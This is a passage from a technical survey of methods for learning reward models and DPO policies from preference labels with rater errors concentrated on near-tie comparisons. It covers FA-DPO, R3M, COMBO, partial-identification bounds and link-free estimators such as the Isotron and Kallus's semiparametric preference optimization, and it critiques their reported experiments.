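Of these studies, only Li and colleagues' concentrated errors on close pairs, and RIME generally did worse in that test than under uniform errors. But the test reversed all the closest labels, which is harsher than the errors raters make on near-ties, and it did not include cDPO, rDPO or the symmetric losses. Nishimori and colleagues list errors on similar responses as a problem for future work.

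## Estimating an error rate for each comparison

A constant correction for near-tie errors is exact at only one size of gap. A more ambitious approach gives each comparison its own flip probability and estimates these probabilities together with the rewards. This can work well when the developer has correctly guessed the pattern of flips, but the labels alone can't confirm the guess.

### The corrected likelihood

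The loss for raters who sometimes answer at random can also be used when the flip probability e is unknown:

−log[e + (1 − 2e)·σ(g)].

Here g is again the predicted gap in favour of the response the rater chose. Hausman and colleagues treat the error rate e as one more parameter, shared by all observations, and look for the weights and e that make the recorded outcomes most likely.

The estimate of a constant error rate e depends almost entirely on easy comparisons, where the share of labels favouring the better response levels off at 1 − e. On closer pairs the logistic curve is nearly straight, and flipped labels only make it less steep, as smaller weights would. For this reason Chatterjee, Bandyopadhyay and Adhya (2016), in *Pseudo-likelihood and bootstrapped pseudo-likelihood inference in logistic regression model with misclassified responses*, warn that the error rates are barely identifiable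 from noisy labels unless enough of the true choice probabilities are below 10 or above 90 per cent.

Detecting flipped labels takes far fewer comparisons when some pairs differ widely in reward. Suppose one feature with a weight of 1 determines the reward, the responses in each pair differ by 0.5, 1 or 2 units, and raters flip 10 per cent of labels. A model with no flips and a weight of 0.73 predicts the share of labels favouring the higher-reward response to within about one percentage point at each difference, so an 80 per cent chance of detecting the flips requires about 23,000 labels. If a quarter of the pairs differ by 4 units instead, about 1,100 labels are enough.

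Near-tie errors cause the constant-rate estimator to fail in another way. In the working example, which has equal numbers of pairs at gaps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, raters flip 8.5 per cent of the labels but almost none on the easiest pairs. The estimator therefore has no ceiling to detect, and the best-fitting constant rate is zero, so the method returns the uncorrected weights.

### Rates that depend on covariates

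*COMBO and COMMA* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2025) describes COMBO, a statistics package that lets error rates vary. It fits one logistic regression for the true outcome and two for the errors, one for each direction. For comparisons, the variables in the error regressions might be the length of the responses or the hour of the rater's shift.

The package first uses the current estimates to calculate how likely each recorded label is to be wrong. With a gap of 1 and a flip probability of 11 per cent, a label favoring the worse response has a 25 per cent chance of being a flip, and a label favoring the better one has a 4 per cent chance. The package then refits the regressions with these probabilities in place of the unknown true labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Hochstedler Webb and Wells note that maximizing the likelihood directly is sensitive to starting values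 and tends to be unstable in large datasets.

The likelihood also stays the same if one reverses the sign of every reward and replaces each flip probability e with 1 − e, because the predicted shares do not change. COMBO chooses the solution with the higher Youden's J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, or 1 − 2e when they are equal. This in effect assumes that raters are right more often than wrong.

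COMBO doesn't need correct labels to check against, but it assumes accurate measurements of the variables the errors depend on. Errors on near-ties depend on the reward gap, which nobody has measured. A model could use its own current estimate of the gap instead, but any distortion in that estimate would also distort the error rates.

### Flipping-aware DPO

Xu and colleagues take this approach with a language model. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), estimates each pair's flip probability from three kinds of feature:

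- the average length of the two responses and the difference in length
- their average log-probability under the current model and the difference, a measure related to perplexity, or how surprising the model finds a text
- their average implied DPO reward and the difference, called the reward margin

All the differences are absolute values, so swapping the responses does not change the features. A logistic regression estimates the flip probability from these features, and the corrected loss above uses that estimate.

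Training starts with a warm-up on the ordinary DPO loss. Then, for each batch of data, the algorithm updates the flip model for some steps with the language model fixed, then the language model with the flip model fixed. The warm-up is necessary because DPO starts from a model whose implied gaps are all zero. When the gap is zero, the predicted share is 50 per cent whatever the flip probability, so the labels can't train the flip model. In a test with 20 per cent of labels flipped, accuracy was 77 to 85 per cent without the warm-up and 97 to 99 per cent with it.

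The corrected loss changes how strongly each label pulls on the model. In ordinary DPO the strength is 1 − σ(g). FA-DPO multiplies it by

(1 − 2e)·σ(g) / [(1 − 2e)·σ(g) + e].

When the gap is 1 and 11 per cent of labels are flipped, this reduces the influence of a label for the better response by 16 per cent and of a label for the worse one by 34 per cent. The difference keeps the fitted gap at 1, whereas ordinary training would shrink it to 0.75. When e is one half, the label has no influence. Above one half, the factor is negative, so the method trains on the opposite label.

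The results look impressive. Xu and colleagues reversed 40 per cent of the training labels, and the table shows the resulting accuracy on clean test pairs and win rates against the starting model, as judged by language models.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy: DPO (%) | ROPO (%) | FA-DPO (%) | Win rate: DPO (%) | ROPO (%) | FA-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9 | 54.1 | 70.8 | 64.4 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
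| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6 | 62.0 | 98.8 | 26.9 | 49.2 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0 | 66.6 | 78.9 | 56.1 | 50.3 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1 | 64.4 | 78.5 | 35.4 | 36.4 | 59.0 |

FA-DPO's advantage in accuracy doesn't always lead to much better responses. For Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, it led DPO by 19 points in accuracy but only 5 in win rate.

### What the added flips test

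These experiments contain almost no near-tie error, because Xu and colleagues removed the close pairs from UltraFeedback and flipped labels using a fixed threshold. They also let the flip model use only the length features in these experiments.

A rule of this kind destroys very little information, because once the flip model has identified the pairs beyond the threshold, it can reverse their labels and recover the original data. That probably explains why FA-DPO's accuracy for Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback was higher with 30 per cent of labels reversed (71.0 per cent) than with 10 per cent (67.2 per cent). Near-tie flips are random, so no method can identify and correct them individually. In the working example, a label on a pair with a gap of 0.5 carries only about 40 per cent as much information as an unflipped label, even if the developer knows the flip probability exactly.

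The runs without added flips are closer to the real problem, because they kept the close pairs in the training set and used all the features. With Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, FA-DPO reached 73.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 70.8 for ROPO and 68.2 for DPO. Its win rate was 66.9 per cent, almost the same as DPO's 67.0. The accuracy gain is encouraging, but the test set still left out the close pairs, and nobody knows which original labels were wrong.

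Xu and colleagues prove that the corrected loss leads to the same rewards as clean labels would if the flip probabilities are right, and that the flip model converges quickly to the right probabilities if the preference probabilities are right. Neither result shows that the flip and preference probabilities converge together when both start out wrong. The second proof also requires every preference probability to stay at least some fixed distance from 50 per cent. As that distance shrinks, the guaranteed speed of convergence falls roughly with its square. The proof therefore excludes exact ties and guarantees only very slow convergence for pairs close to them.

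### Many flip rates fit the same labels

Suppose 68 per cent of raters choose the first of two responses. A gap of 1 with 11 per cent flips produces this share, but so does a gap of 0.754 with no flips, a gap of 2 with 26 per cent or a gap of 4 with 31 per cent. For any gap with a true preference s above the recorded share p, the flip probability

e = (s − p)/(2s − 1)

fits exactly. More raters would measure the 68 per cent more precisely without favouring any of these explanations.

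The ambiguity remains even with several pairs. The responses A, B and C from earlier have true gaps of 0.5, 2 and 2.5, and near-tie error rates of 18, 4 and 2 per cent. If all the gaps were twice as large, flip rates of 33, 14 and 9 per cent would give the same recorded shares. These rates also fall as the gap grows, so they too fit the assumption that errors concentrate on near ties. If flip rates can vary freely, any rewards fit as long as they rank each pair the way most raters did and every gap is at least as large as the log-odds implied by the recorded shares.

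*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019), a paper on classification, also notes that error rates that vary from case to case cannot be identified from noisy examples without an additional assumption. Many methods use anchor points, which are cases whose true label is certain, because any different label recorded there must be an error. In a comparison dataset, an anchor point would be a pair on which raters have no real doubt. Such pairs reveal the flip rate for easy comparisons, but under near-tie error that rate is no guide to the rate for close ones.

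If errors favour one side, the labels can even fail to show which response is better. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, let the error rate depend on both the case and its true label, as it would if raters often mistook length for quality. They prove that, in the worst case, no method trained only on noisy labels can avoid a classification error proportional to the average noise rate. Ordinary, uncorrected training already achieves the best possible bound. Flips that are equally likely in both directions are less harmful, because the majority of labels still favours the better response and only the size of the gap between responses is uncertain.

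FA-DPO and COMBO get definite answers because they assume particular curves for the preferences and the errors. If the link function is exactly logistic and the flip curve has only a few unknown numbers, a large enough dataset can determine all of them. But the estimated flip rates then absorb any mistake in the assumed link. Take raters who follow Thurstone's model, with its normal curve, and never flip a label. For recorded shares up to about 99 per cent, their choices are identical to those of Bradley–Terry raters with this error curve:

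| Thurstone gap, no flips | Share for the better response (%) | Bradley–Terry gap | Flip probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Close to 50 | Close to 0 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 69.1 | 1 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 84.1 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 4 | 0.5 |

A developer who fitted the corrected likelihood to these labels could find convincing evidence of near-tie error where there was none. The two explanations agree on the ratios between gaps in this example, so the rewards would be correct except for their scale, but the estimated error rates would be a poor reason to retrain the raters.

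### A separate correction for each label

R3M, the method of Bukharin et al., makes no assumption about which pairs attract errors. It adds a correction to the predicted gap of every record and charges a penalty of r for each unit of correction, where r is between 0 and 1. The penalty keeps most corrections at zero, much as the lasso does with regression coefficients. For a record with predicted gap g, the best correction is

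max[0, log(1/r − 1) − g].

A label therefore receives a positive correction when its predicted gap is below a threshold. With r at 0.9, the threshold is −2.2, so only labels that contradict a wide predicted gap receive one. With r at 0.1, the threshold is 2.2, so every label on a close pair receives one, whether it is right or wrong.

Substituting the correction back into the loss shows what the method does. Each label pulls on the rewards as in ordinary training, but never with a strength above r. If a share p of many labels favours the better response and p is above r, the fitted odds are p/[r(1 − p)] − 1. If p is below r, nothing changes. Under the near-tie error of the working example, this gives the following gaps for a single pair:

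| True gap | No correction | R3M, r = 0.9 | R3M, r = 0.5 | R3M, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 2.54 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 3.01 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 2.33 | 4.02 |
| 4 | 3.74 | 3.82 | 4.42 | 6.04 |

A high penalty leaves the close pairs uncorrected, while with a low one, every majority looks decisive. The middle setting comes close to the truth, but only because it happens to suit this error curve. If raters never flipped a label, the same setting would double very small gaps.

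The theorem behind R3M supports the method less than it seems to, because its proof sets the penalty at a level equivalent to r = 1. At that level every fitted correction is zero, since each unit of correction lowers the loss on a record by less than one unit. The theorem in effect describes an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, which can tolerate wrong labels if their share of the dataset approaches zero as the dataset grows.

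Bukharin et al. tested R3M on three simulated robots, with ten runs per setting. It nearly always did better than ordinary training. On the Ant task, it raised the return from 67 to 85 per cent of what an agent trained on the true reward achieved. The errors in that test came from a Bradley–Terry model with a higher temperature, as in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. Such errors shrink all gaps by the same factor, so the improvement can't come from correcting the ratios between gaps. A second test reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest true gaps, the opposite of near-tie error, and a third simulated raters who gave more weight to recent events.

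With Llama-2 7B and the original human labels, R3M raised DPO's win rate from 59.9 to 64.1 per cent on dialogue and from 57.7 to 62.1 per cent on summaries. It gave positive corrections to 1.2 per cent of the dialogue labels and 10.8 per cent of the summary labels. Bukharin et al. suggest that the summary data may contain more errors. But these shares also depend on the penalty and the spread of the model's rewards, so they aren't estimates of an error rate. An AI judge agreed less often with the labels that received corrections, which suggests that at least some of them were wrong.

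### Checking a subsample

A more direct way to learn the error rates is to obtain correct labels for part of the data, which Chatterjee and colleagues call the validation sample. They estimate the error rates from this sample by counting, insert them into the likelihood for the whole dataset, and estimate only the weights. This works better than estimating the error rates and weights together, which can give nonsensical error rates even in large samples. They extend the method to groups with different error rates, using a separate validation sample for each group.

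A developer could group comparisons by the predicted gap between the two responses. If the true flip rate in a group is 18 per cent, checking about 230 pairs would measure it to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Checking every group this way is affordable and would show whether errors concentrate on close pairs.

The harder problem is deciding which label is correct. In the two-stage model, a flip is a label that departs from the rater's own preference, and an expert may have a different preference. At a gap of 0.5, two people who follow Bradley–Terry and never flip disagree on 47 per cent of pairs. A developer who treated the expert's choice as the truth would estimate a flip rate of 47 per cent when the real rate was zero. Asking the original raters to reconsider their choices, with more time and without seeing their first answers, would be better. This works if their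 preferences are stable and they no longer make slips, though they may still miss the same hidden bug.

If experts have the same spread of preferences as the raters but don't flip, the developer can also estimate the flip rate by comparing the share of each group that chooses the better response, without matching individual labels. If 62 per cent of experts and 58 per cent of raters choose it, the formula above gives a flip rate of about 17 per cent. But this estimate is sensitive to small errors in the experts' share, so the same precision takes about 2,800 expert labels, even if the raters' share is known exactly.

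### Changing the errors without changing the preferences

*Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (Mondal and Wang, 2024) shows what economists can learn from a variable that affects only the true outcome or only the errors. When raters err more often on close comparisons, no variable can affect only the preference, because anything that changes the reward gap also changes the probability of a flipped label. Fatigue and time pressure more plausibly affect only the errors, and a developer can assign time limits at random.

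Suppose 62 per cent of unhurried raters and 58 per cent of hurried ones choose the better response in a group of similar pairs. The hurried raters then flip 17 per cent of their labels if the unhurried raters never flip, and 23 per cent if the unhurried raters flip 10 per cent of theirs. The experiment thus gives a lower limit on the hurried raters' flip rate but doesn't identify either group's rate exactly.

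Mondal and Wang's own bounds are much wider because they allow the two directions of error to have different rates. For these shares, the bounds on the true preference are 10 and 100 per cent. Assuming equal rates raises the lower bound to 62 per cent, so the narrower range depends heavily on that assumption.

The experiment also fails if time pressure changes raters' preferences. People with 30 seconds per pair may judge mainly by length and format. Random assignment gives both groups similar pairs but doesn't prevent them from applying different standards.

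### Bounds instead of a single estimate

When a developer can't determine the flip rate but can defend an upper limit on it, the labels still restrict the gap. With equal rates in both directions, flips only pull shares towards 50 per cent, so the implied log-odds are the smallest possible gap. The largest possible gap follows from the upper limit on flips:

| Share for the better response (%) | Smallest gap | Largest gap, flips ≤ 2% | Flips ≤ 10% | Flips ≤ 20% | Flips ≤ 30% |
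|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 68 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 1.39 | 2.94 |
| 85 | 1.73 | 1.85 | 2.71 | no limit | no limit |

If errors can favour one side, the bounds on the gap widen in both directions. For a share of 68 per cent and at most 10 per cent errors of each kind, Mondal and Wang's formula gives a gap between 0.59 and 1.13, compared with 0.75 to 0.97 when the two error rates are equal.

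The upper limit on the error rate can differ between close and easy pairs. Suppose a checked subsample supports limits of 30 per cent for pairs with a 58 per cent share and 5 per cent for pairs with an 85 per cent share. The larger gap is then between 2 and 6.4 times the smaller one. The true ratio in the working example is 4, and an uncorrected fit gives 5.5 with no indication of its uncertainty. The range would show a developer that these labels aren't enough to determine whether one quality is worth five times another.

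For a model with features, every pair gives its own bounds, and the method keeps all weights whose predicted preferences satisfy them. Mondal and Wang compared a version of this method, which doesn't assume a link function, with the constant-rate estimator of Hausman and colleagues. In their simulations, the error rates varied with one variable, from 0 to 20 per cent in one direction and from 20 to 40 per cent in the other. With 2,000 observations and a correctly assumed normal link, the constant-rate estimator had a typical error of 0.24 on that variable's coefficient, compared with 0.33 to 0.36 for the endpoints of the estimated bounds. When the link was also wrong, the constant-rate estimator's error rose to 0.44, while the error for the endpoints stayed at 0.32 to 0.38.

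## Fitting rewards without assuming the link function

Estimating a flip probability for each comparison requires an assumption about the link function, the flip curve or both. A developer can instead leave the whole curve that maps reward gaps to recorded shares unspecified and assume only that it rises. The curve still rises when raters make near-tie errors, and with a rich enough dataset, this assumption suffices to recover the relative sizes of the gaps.

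### The order that flips preserve

In the two-stage model, the recorded share p rises with the true gap, just as the true preference s does, as long as the flip probability e stays below one half and does not increase with the size of the gap. Sorting comparisons by recorded share therefore also sorts them by true gap. In the working example, the curve for p has a slope of 0.10 at a gap of zero, compared with 0.25 for the logistic curve, but it never falls.

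Menon and colleagues prove this for a broader class of errors, which they call boundary-consistent noise. Let f₁ be the chance that a preference for the first response flips, and f₀ the chance that a preference for the second one does. Both may depend on the gap d, and their sum must stay below 1. The model has three conditions:

- A score, here the gap, puts the cases in the same order as the true preference probabilities.
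- Each flip rate rises until raters are evenly split and falls beyond that point.
- The difference f₁ − f₀ never rises as d increases.

The last condition holds automatically when the two rates are equal, as they are in the two-stage model.

Under these conditions the recorded shares preserve the order of the true preferences, and a model that ranks cases well by the recorded labels also ranks them well by the clean ones. The measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a random record labelled 1 gets a higher predicted gap than a random record labelled 0. In the working example, if the responses appear on the page in random order, a model's shortfall from the best possible AUC is at most 2.5 times as large on clean labels as on recorded labels, the same factor as for classification errors.

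Menon and colleagues also show that if the true preference depends on the features only through a weighted sum w·x, the recorded share also depends on them only through that sum. The flips change only the curve relating the sum to the share, so a method that learns this curve from the data can avoid the distorted weights of a Bradley–Terry fit.

### Where the order breaks

If the flip rate is above one half, most labels favour the worse response, and no method that relies on the majority label can correct this. A flip rate that stays below one half can also do damage if it rises with the gap between the responses. In one of Menon and colleagues' examples, the flip rate is half of s, the true rate at which raters prefer the better response, so the better response receives a share s(3/2 − s) of the labels. That share is 56 per cent when s is 75 per cent, but only 54 per cent when s is 90 per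 cent.

The logistic curve is nearly flat on easy comparisons, so a slow rise in the flip rate is enough to make the recorded share for the higher-reward response fall as the reward gap grows. If the flip rate goes from 10 per cent at a gap of 4 to 13 per cent at a gap of 5, that share falls from 88.6 to 86.5 per cent. Raters who stop reading carefully once a comparison looks obvious could produce this pattern.

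The condition on f₁ − f₀ rules out some errors that favour one side. Suppose raters who prefer the shorter response switch to the longer one a fifth of the time, but only when the longer one is in fact worse. A longer response that is worse by 0.1 then wins 58 per cent of comparisons, while one that is better by 0.1 wins only 52.5 per cent. Menon and colleagues use a downward jump of this kind to show that the condition is necessary. If raters instead switch from the longer response to the shorter one, the jump is upward and the win rates stay in the right order.

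The flip rate must also depend only on the gap. In the earlier example, raters flipped 20 per cent of labels on derivations and 5 per cent on layout. A derivation that is better by 1.2 gets 66 per cent of the labels, while a layout that is better by only 1 gets 71 per cent. The majority is right in both cases, but we can no longer tell from the shares which gap is larger.

### How adding up reveals the size of gaps

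We can compare the sizes of reward gaps without knowing the link function, because gaps add up. Suppose response X beats Y in 68 per cent of comparisons and Y beats Z in 68 per cent. If the same rising curve relates reward gap to win share for every pair, the two gaps are equal, so the gap between X and Z is exactly twice as large. If X beats Z in 85 per cent of comparisons, then any other pair with an 85 per cent share also has twice the gap of a pair with a 68 per cent share.

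These are the shares for true gaps of 1 and 2 under the near-tie error of the working example. Bradley–Terry converts them to gaps of 0.75 and 1.73, a ratio of 2.3. The ruler gives the correct ratio of 2 without needing the error rates. Adding a response halfway between X and Y would let the ruler measure smaller gaps, and a longer chain would let it measure larger ones.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves the general result. Suppose some candidate rewards have gaps t that are consistent with the recorded shares, so that the true gap is m(t) for a function m that never decreases. For any three responses to a prompt, both the true gaps and the candidate gaps must add up, which requires

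m(t₁₂) + m(t₂₃) = m(t₁₂ + t₂₃).

This is Cauchy's functional equation, and its only non-decreasing solutions on an interval around zero have the form m(t) = a·t. Any other distortion of the gaps would make some triple inconsistent. The candidate rewards therefore equal the true ones except for a common scale and a constant for each prompt.

If each prompt has only two possible responses, the argument shows only that m treats positive and negative gaps alike. At least three responses are necessary, but three particular responses are not enough. For A, B and C from the earlier example, any rewards with a smaller gap between A and B than between B and C reproduce the order of the recorded shares, so the larger gap could be 1.1 or 100 times the smaller. The proof requires triples with every combination of a gap and a small further gap within the range of the rewards, and raters must have some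 chance of seeing all three pairs in each triple.

Drawing both responses independently from the same language model gives every possible pair a chance of appearing. But in a typical dataset each response appears only once, so the reward scale is only as reliable as the features that link similar responses.

In a linear reward model, differences in two features that win the same share of comparisons reveal the ratio of the features' weights. If four units of one feature and one unit of another both win 85 per cent of comparisons, the second weight is four times the first. If every pair in a dataset differs by one unit of a single feature, the dataset has no such match and shows only which weight is larger. Bradley–Terry returned a ratio of 5.5 for that dataset, when the true ratio was 4, by relying on the logistic curve for information missing from the labels.

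A developer still cannot tell from the labels alone how many of them are flips. Menon and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the true link can calculate the flip rate at each gap as (p − s)/(1 − 2s), where p is the recorded share and s is the share the true link predicts. But this requires knowing the scale of the rewards, which a freely fitted curve leaves undetermined. The formula is also least reliable near ties, where its denominator approaches zero. At a gap of 0.5, an error of one percentage point in the recorded share changes the inferred flip rate by four points.

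Losing the reward's scale matters little when a policy is trained with a Kullback–Leibler penalty, because adjusting the penalty's strength compensates for it. Kallus sets the average divergence from the starting model in advance, then uses unlabeled prompts to find the penalty strength that produces it.

### Using only the sign of the gap

The economist Charles Manski proposed the maximum score estimator in 1975, and it assumes even less. It picks the weights that make the sign of the predicted gap match the label in as many records as possible. It requires only that the better response wins most of its comparisons. The flip rate can vary with the topic, the rater or the length of the text, provided it stays below one half.

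Maximum score could therefore handle the derivations and layouts. Suppose that in some pairs one response has the better derivation and the other has the better layout, by varying amounts. The majority preference then switches from one response to the other where the two advantages exactly balance, whatever the error rate on each quality. The estimator would give the two qualities equal weight, while the Bradley–Terry fit gave them weights of 0.57 and 0.89.

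This works for linear rewards because the boundary between winning and losing fixes the direction of the weights. Kallus shows that for a flexible reward model, the signs of the reward differences determine much less. Rewards of 2.5, 2 and 0 give the same sign on every pair as rewards of 2.5, 0.1 and 0, so this method could not distinguish them with any number of labels. It can recover only the ranking within each prompt, as with the symmetric losses. The sigmoid loss is a smoothed version of maximum score.

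The maximum score estimator also converges slowly. According to Kallus's survey of the econometric literature, the error in its estimated weights falls as the inverse cube root of the number of observations, so reducing the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many labels. Methods that use the whole curve can need only 100 times as many. Maximum score relies on labels near the point where the recorded share crosses 50 per cent, and near-tie errors weaken the labels most there.

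Sun and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, and they let the rater's accuracy be any increasing function of the gap. However, their guarantee assumes that the model agrees with more than 85 per cent of the noisy labels. In the earlier test set with four sizes of gap, errors on near-ties limited even a perfect reward model to 77 per cent agreement, so the theorem is of little use for datasets where rater errors are a concern.

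*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) applies the same minimal assumption, that preferences are positively related to rewards, to reinforcement learning. It updates the policy from comparisons between batches of trajectories, without needing the formula that links preferences to rewards.

### Alternating between weights and a curve

The Isotron, an algorithm Kalai and Sastry published in 2009, alternates between fitting the curve and fitting the weights. With the weights fixed, it sorts the records by predicted gap and fits the non-decreasing curve closest to the labels. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the remaining differences between the labels and the curve, and repeats both steps.

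A procedure called pool adjacent violators fits the curve. Suppose five comparisons, sorted by predicted gap, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third are out of order, so the procedure replaces both with their average, giving 0, ½, ½, 1 and 1. With thousands of records, the result is a step function that follows the recorded share. Entering every comparison in both orders would make the function symmetric, so the predicted preference would not depend on which response comes first.

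For a variant that also limits the steepness of the curve, the upper bound on the squared error in the predicted shares shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of records. Menon and colleagues combine this bound with their results on order to prove that, given enough records, the method ranks cases correctly by their clean labels, even when the true link and the flip rates are unknown.

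They first tested the Isotron on artificial points in two dimensions, with label errors concentrated near the boundary between the classes. After training on 5,000 noisy labels, it classified 99.5 per cent of clean test points correctly. They then used images of handwritten digits, 0 against 9 from the USPS collection and 6 against 7 from MNIST. They discarded images too close to a linear boundary and flipped training labels most often near it. They compared the Isotron with ridge regression, which fits a straight line to the labels. The table gives average accuracy on clean test labels over 25 rounds of flipping.

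| USPS labels flipped (%) | Ridge (%) | Isotron (%) | MNIST labels flipped (%) | Ridge (%) | Isotron (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 0.04 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| 0.2 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 0.4 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| 2.2 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 4.3 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| 11.8 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 16.0 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| 26.6 | 89.9 | 92.4 | 30.0 | 94.5 | 95.7 |
| 37.7 | 74.1 | 78.6 | 39.5 | 82.6 | 87.7 |
| 43.8 | 61.9 | 64.7 | 44.6 | 68.7 | 80.9 |

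The Isotron did clearly worse on USPS with 11.8 per cent of labels flipped, and very slightly worse on USPS at 2.2 per cent and on MNIST at 16 per cent. Its largest gain was 12 points, on MNIST with almost half the labels flipped. On USPS, the gain at the highest flip rate was smaller than the standard error of the Isotron's average. If the early RLHF raters were wrong in 18 to 28 per cent of comparisons, their error rates were in the range where the Isotron's advantage begins.

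A more serious limitation for reward models is that the experiment used label noise for which ordinary logistic regression has the correct link, and Menon and colleagues did not test logistic regression. Every digit had a definite true label, which was flipped with probability 1/(1 + exp(α|z|)), where z measures the distance from the boundary and α sets the error rate. Flipping error-free labels at this rate gives exactly the logistic curve, as in the earlier description of a rater with skill b. The experiment therefore shows that the Isotron can beat a straight line, but not whether it can beat Bradley–Terry.

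### Ranking comparisons against one another

In 1987, the econometrician Aaron Han proposed the maximum rank correlation estimator, which fits the weights without assuming a link function. It pairs each comparison that the first response won with each one that the first response lost. It then chooses the weights for which the predicted gap, the first response's predicted reward minus the second's, is larger in the won comparison for as many pairs as possible. For yes-or-no labels, this is the same as maximizing the AUC.

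Suppose one comparison has a true gap of 2 and another a gap of 0.5. Under near-tie error, the first response wins 85 per cent of the time at the larger gap and 58 per cent at the smaller. When it wins only one of the two comparisons, it wins the one with the larger gap 81 per cent of the time. This percentage depends on the errors, but it is above one half whenever the win probability rises with the gap, so the method doesn't need its exact value.

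Maximum score compares each gap only with zero, whereas maximum rank correlation compares it with all the other gaps in the data. This gives maximum rank correlation information about the size of the gaps, so its error can fall with the square root of the number of observations. But it assumes that the same link function holds for every comparison. If flips are more common on derivations than on layout, comparing a derivation gap with a layout gap can give the wrong answer even when the majority of raters is right on both.

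### Three learners for language models

Kallus adapts these econometric methods to language models. As in DPO, the predicted gaps come from the policy. All three of his methods choose the policy whose predicted gaps best explain the labels when the link function is unknown.

Profiled SPO (PSPO) finds the best non-decreasing curve for each candidate policy and keeps the policy with the highest likelihood. In practice, much like the Isotron, it alternates between taking some training steps with the curve fixed and refitting the curve. Kallus proves that it converges to the right policy but doesn't prove how fast.

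Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) estimates the curve by averaging the labels of comparisons with similar predicted gaps, leaving out the label it is about to predict. Its advantage is that small errors in the estimated curve have an effect proportional to their square, which quickly becomes negligible as the errors shrink. The method doesn't require the curve to rise, so it cannot distinguish a set of rewards from the same rewards with their signs flipped. Kallus resolves this after training by checking whether the predicted gaps correlate positively with the labels.

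Ranking SPO (RSPO) maximizes the AUC. The exact AUC changes in jumps and gives no gradient for training a network, so Kallus substitutes a smooth loss. Let gᵢ be the predicted gap in favour of the chosen response in record i. If one reverses the two responses in record j, the first response loses and its predicted gap is −gⱼ. A correct ranking requires gᵢ to be larger than −gⱼ, which means that gᵢ + gⱼ should be positive. The loss for the two records is

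log[1 + exp(−gᵢ − gⱼ)],

and the method sums it over all pairs of records in a batch. Kallus calls this version pairs-of-pairs DPO.

The smooth loss brings back much of the problem that the ranking was meant to avoid. For a pair of responses with recorded share p, the expected loss is lowest when the fitted gap g equals log(p/(1 − p)), the same implied log-odds that Bradley–Terry fits. This also holds for data with many different pairs, if the model can set each gap freely. For A, B and C, where the gaps must add up, the smooth loss gives fitted gaps of about 0.35 and 1.80. Their ratio is 5.1, compared with 5.2 under Bradley–Terry and a true ratio of 4.

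Kallus states that the RSPO theorem covers the exact AUC, not this smooth substitute. He cites results showing that a low smooth loss implies a good ranking, but those results apply when the loss is close to its unrestricted minimum. Rewards that must add up cannot quite reach that minimum under near-tie error.

### Tests with errors on close pairs

Kallus's experiments are the most relevant yet for near-tie error, although he describes them as tests of a wrong link function. He generates labels from the average of two logistic curves, one shifted to the left and one to the right by the same amount. The result is flat near zero and steep further out. With h as the shift on the scale of the Bradley–Terry gap d, this curve is identical to Bradley–Terry choices followed by flips at the rate

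e = ½·(cosh h − 1)/(cosh d + cosh h),

where cosh x is the average of exp(x) and exp(−x). The flip rate is highest at a tie, falls as the gap grows and never reaches one half, so it is near-tie error in the sense used here.

| Errors | Flips at a tie (%) | At a gap of 2 (%) | At a gap of 4 (%) | At a gap of 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 1 | 11 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Shift of 2 | 29 | 18 | 4 | 0.1 |
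| Shift of 4 | 46 | 42 | 24 | 0.9 |
| Shift of 6 | 49.5 | 49 | 44 | 6 |
| Working example | 30 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

In the synthetic test, a small neural network took 20 random numbers as input and chose one of ten actions. Another network of the same design supplied the true rewards. Kallus trained each method on 1,000 comparisons, repeated the experiment 1,000 times for shifts between 0 and 6, and measured the average true reward at a fixed divergence from the starting policy.

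All the methods did well without a shift. As the shift grew, DPO got steadily worse. RSPO was somewhat more robust at small shifts but also declined, as the calculation above would predict. Kallus attributes the decline to RSPO's logistic loss. OSPO did best at every shift, while PSPO scored lower but stayed nearly constant.

This is good evidence that learning the curve can help when errors concentrate on close pairs. But the largest shifts are far larger than the annotation studies suggest, and shifts of 1 and 2 are more realistic. At a shift of 6, raters are nearly guessing on pairs with a gap of 4, where Bradley–Terry raters would choose the better response 98 per cent of the time. The network in this test is also guaranteed to be able to represent the best policy, because a network of the same design generated the rewards.

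The test on a language model is much smaller. Kallus used Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, to generate two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and treated a public reward model's scores as the true rewards. He rescaled the differences in score to a standard deviation of 1. If these differences are roughly normal, Bradley–Terry choices already favor the lower-scoring response in about a third of the pairs before any shift.

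Much as in the synthetic test, the methods differed little when the link was logistic, and DPO fell further behind as the shift increased. OSPO and PSPO were noisier than before, and RSPO was the most stable of the three. Kallus asks readers to interpret the results qualitatively, which is wise because he repeated each run only four times, trained for 100 batches of four comparisons, and scored the policies on 64 of the prompts that the training data came from.

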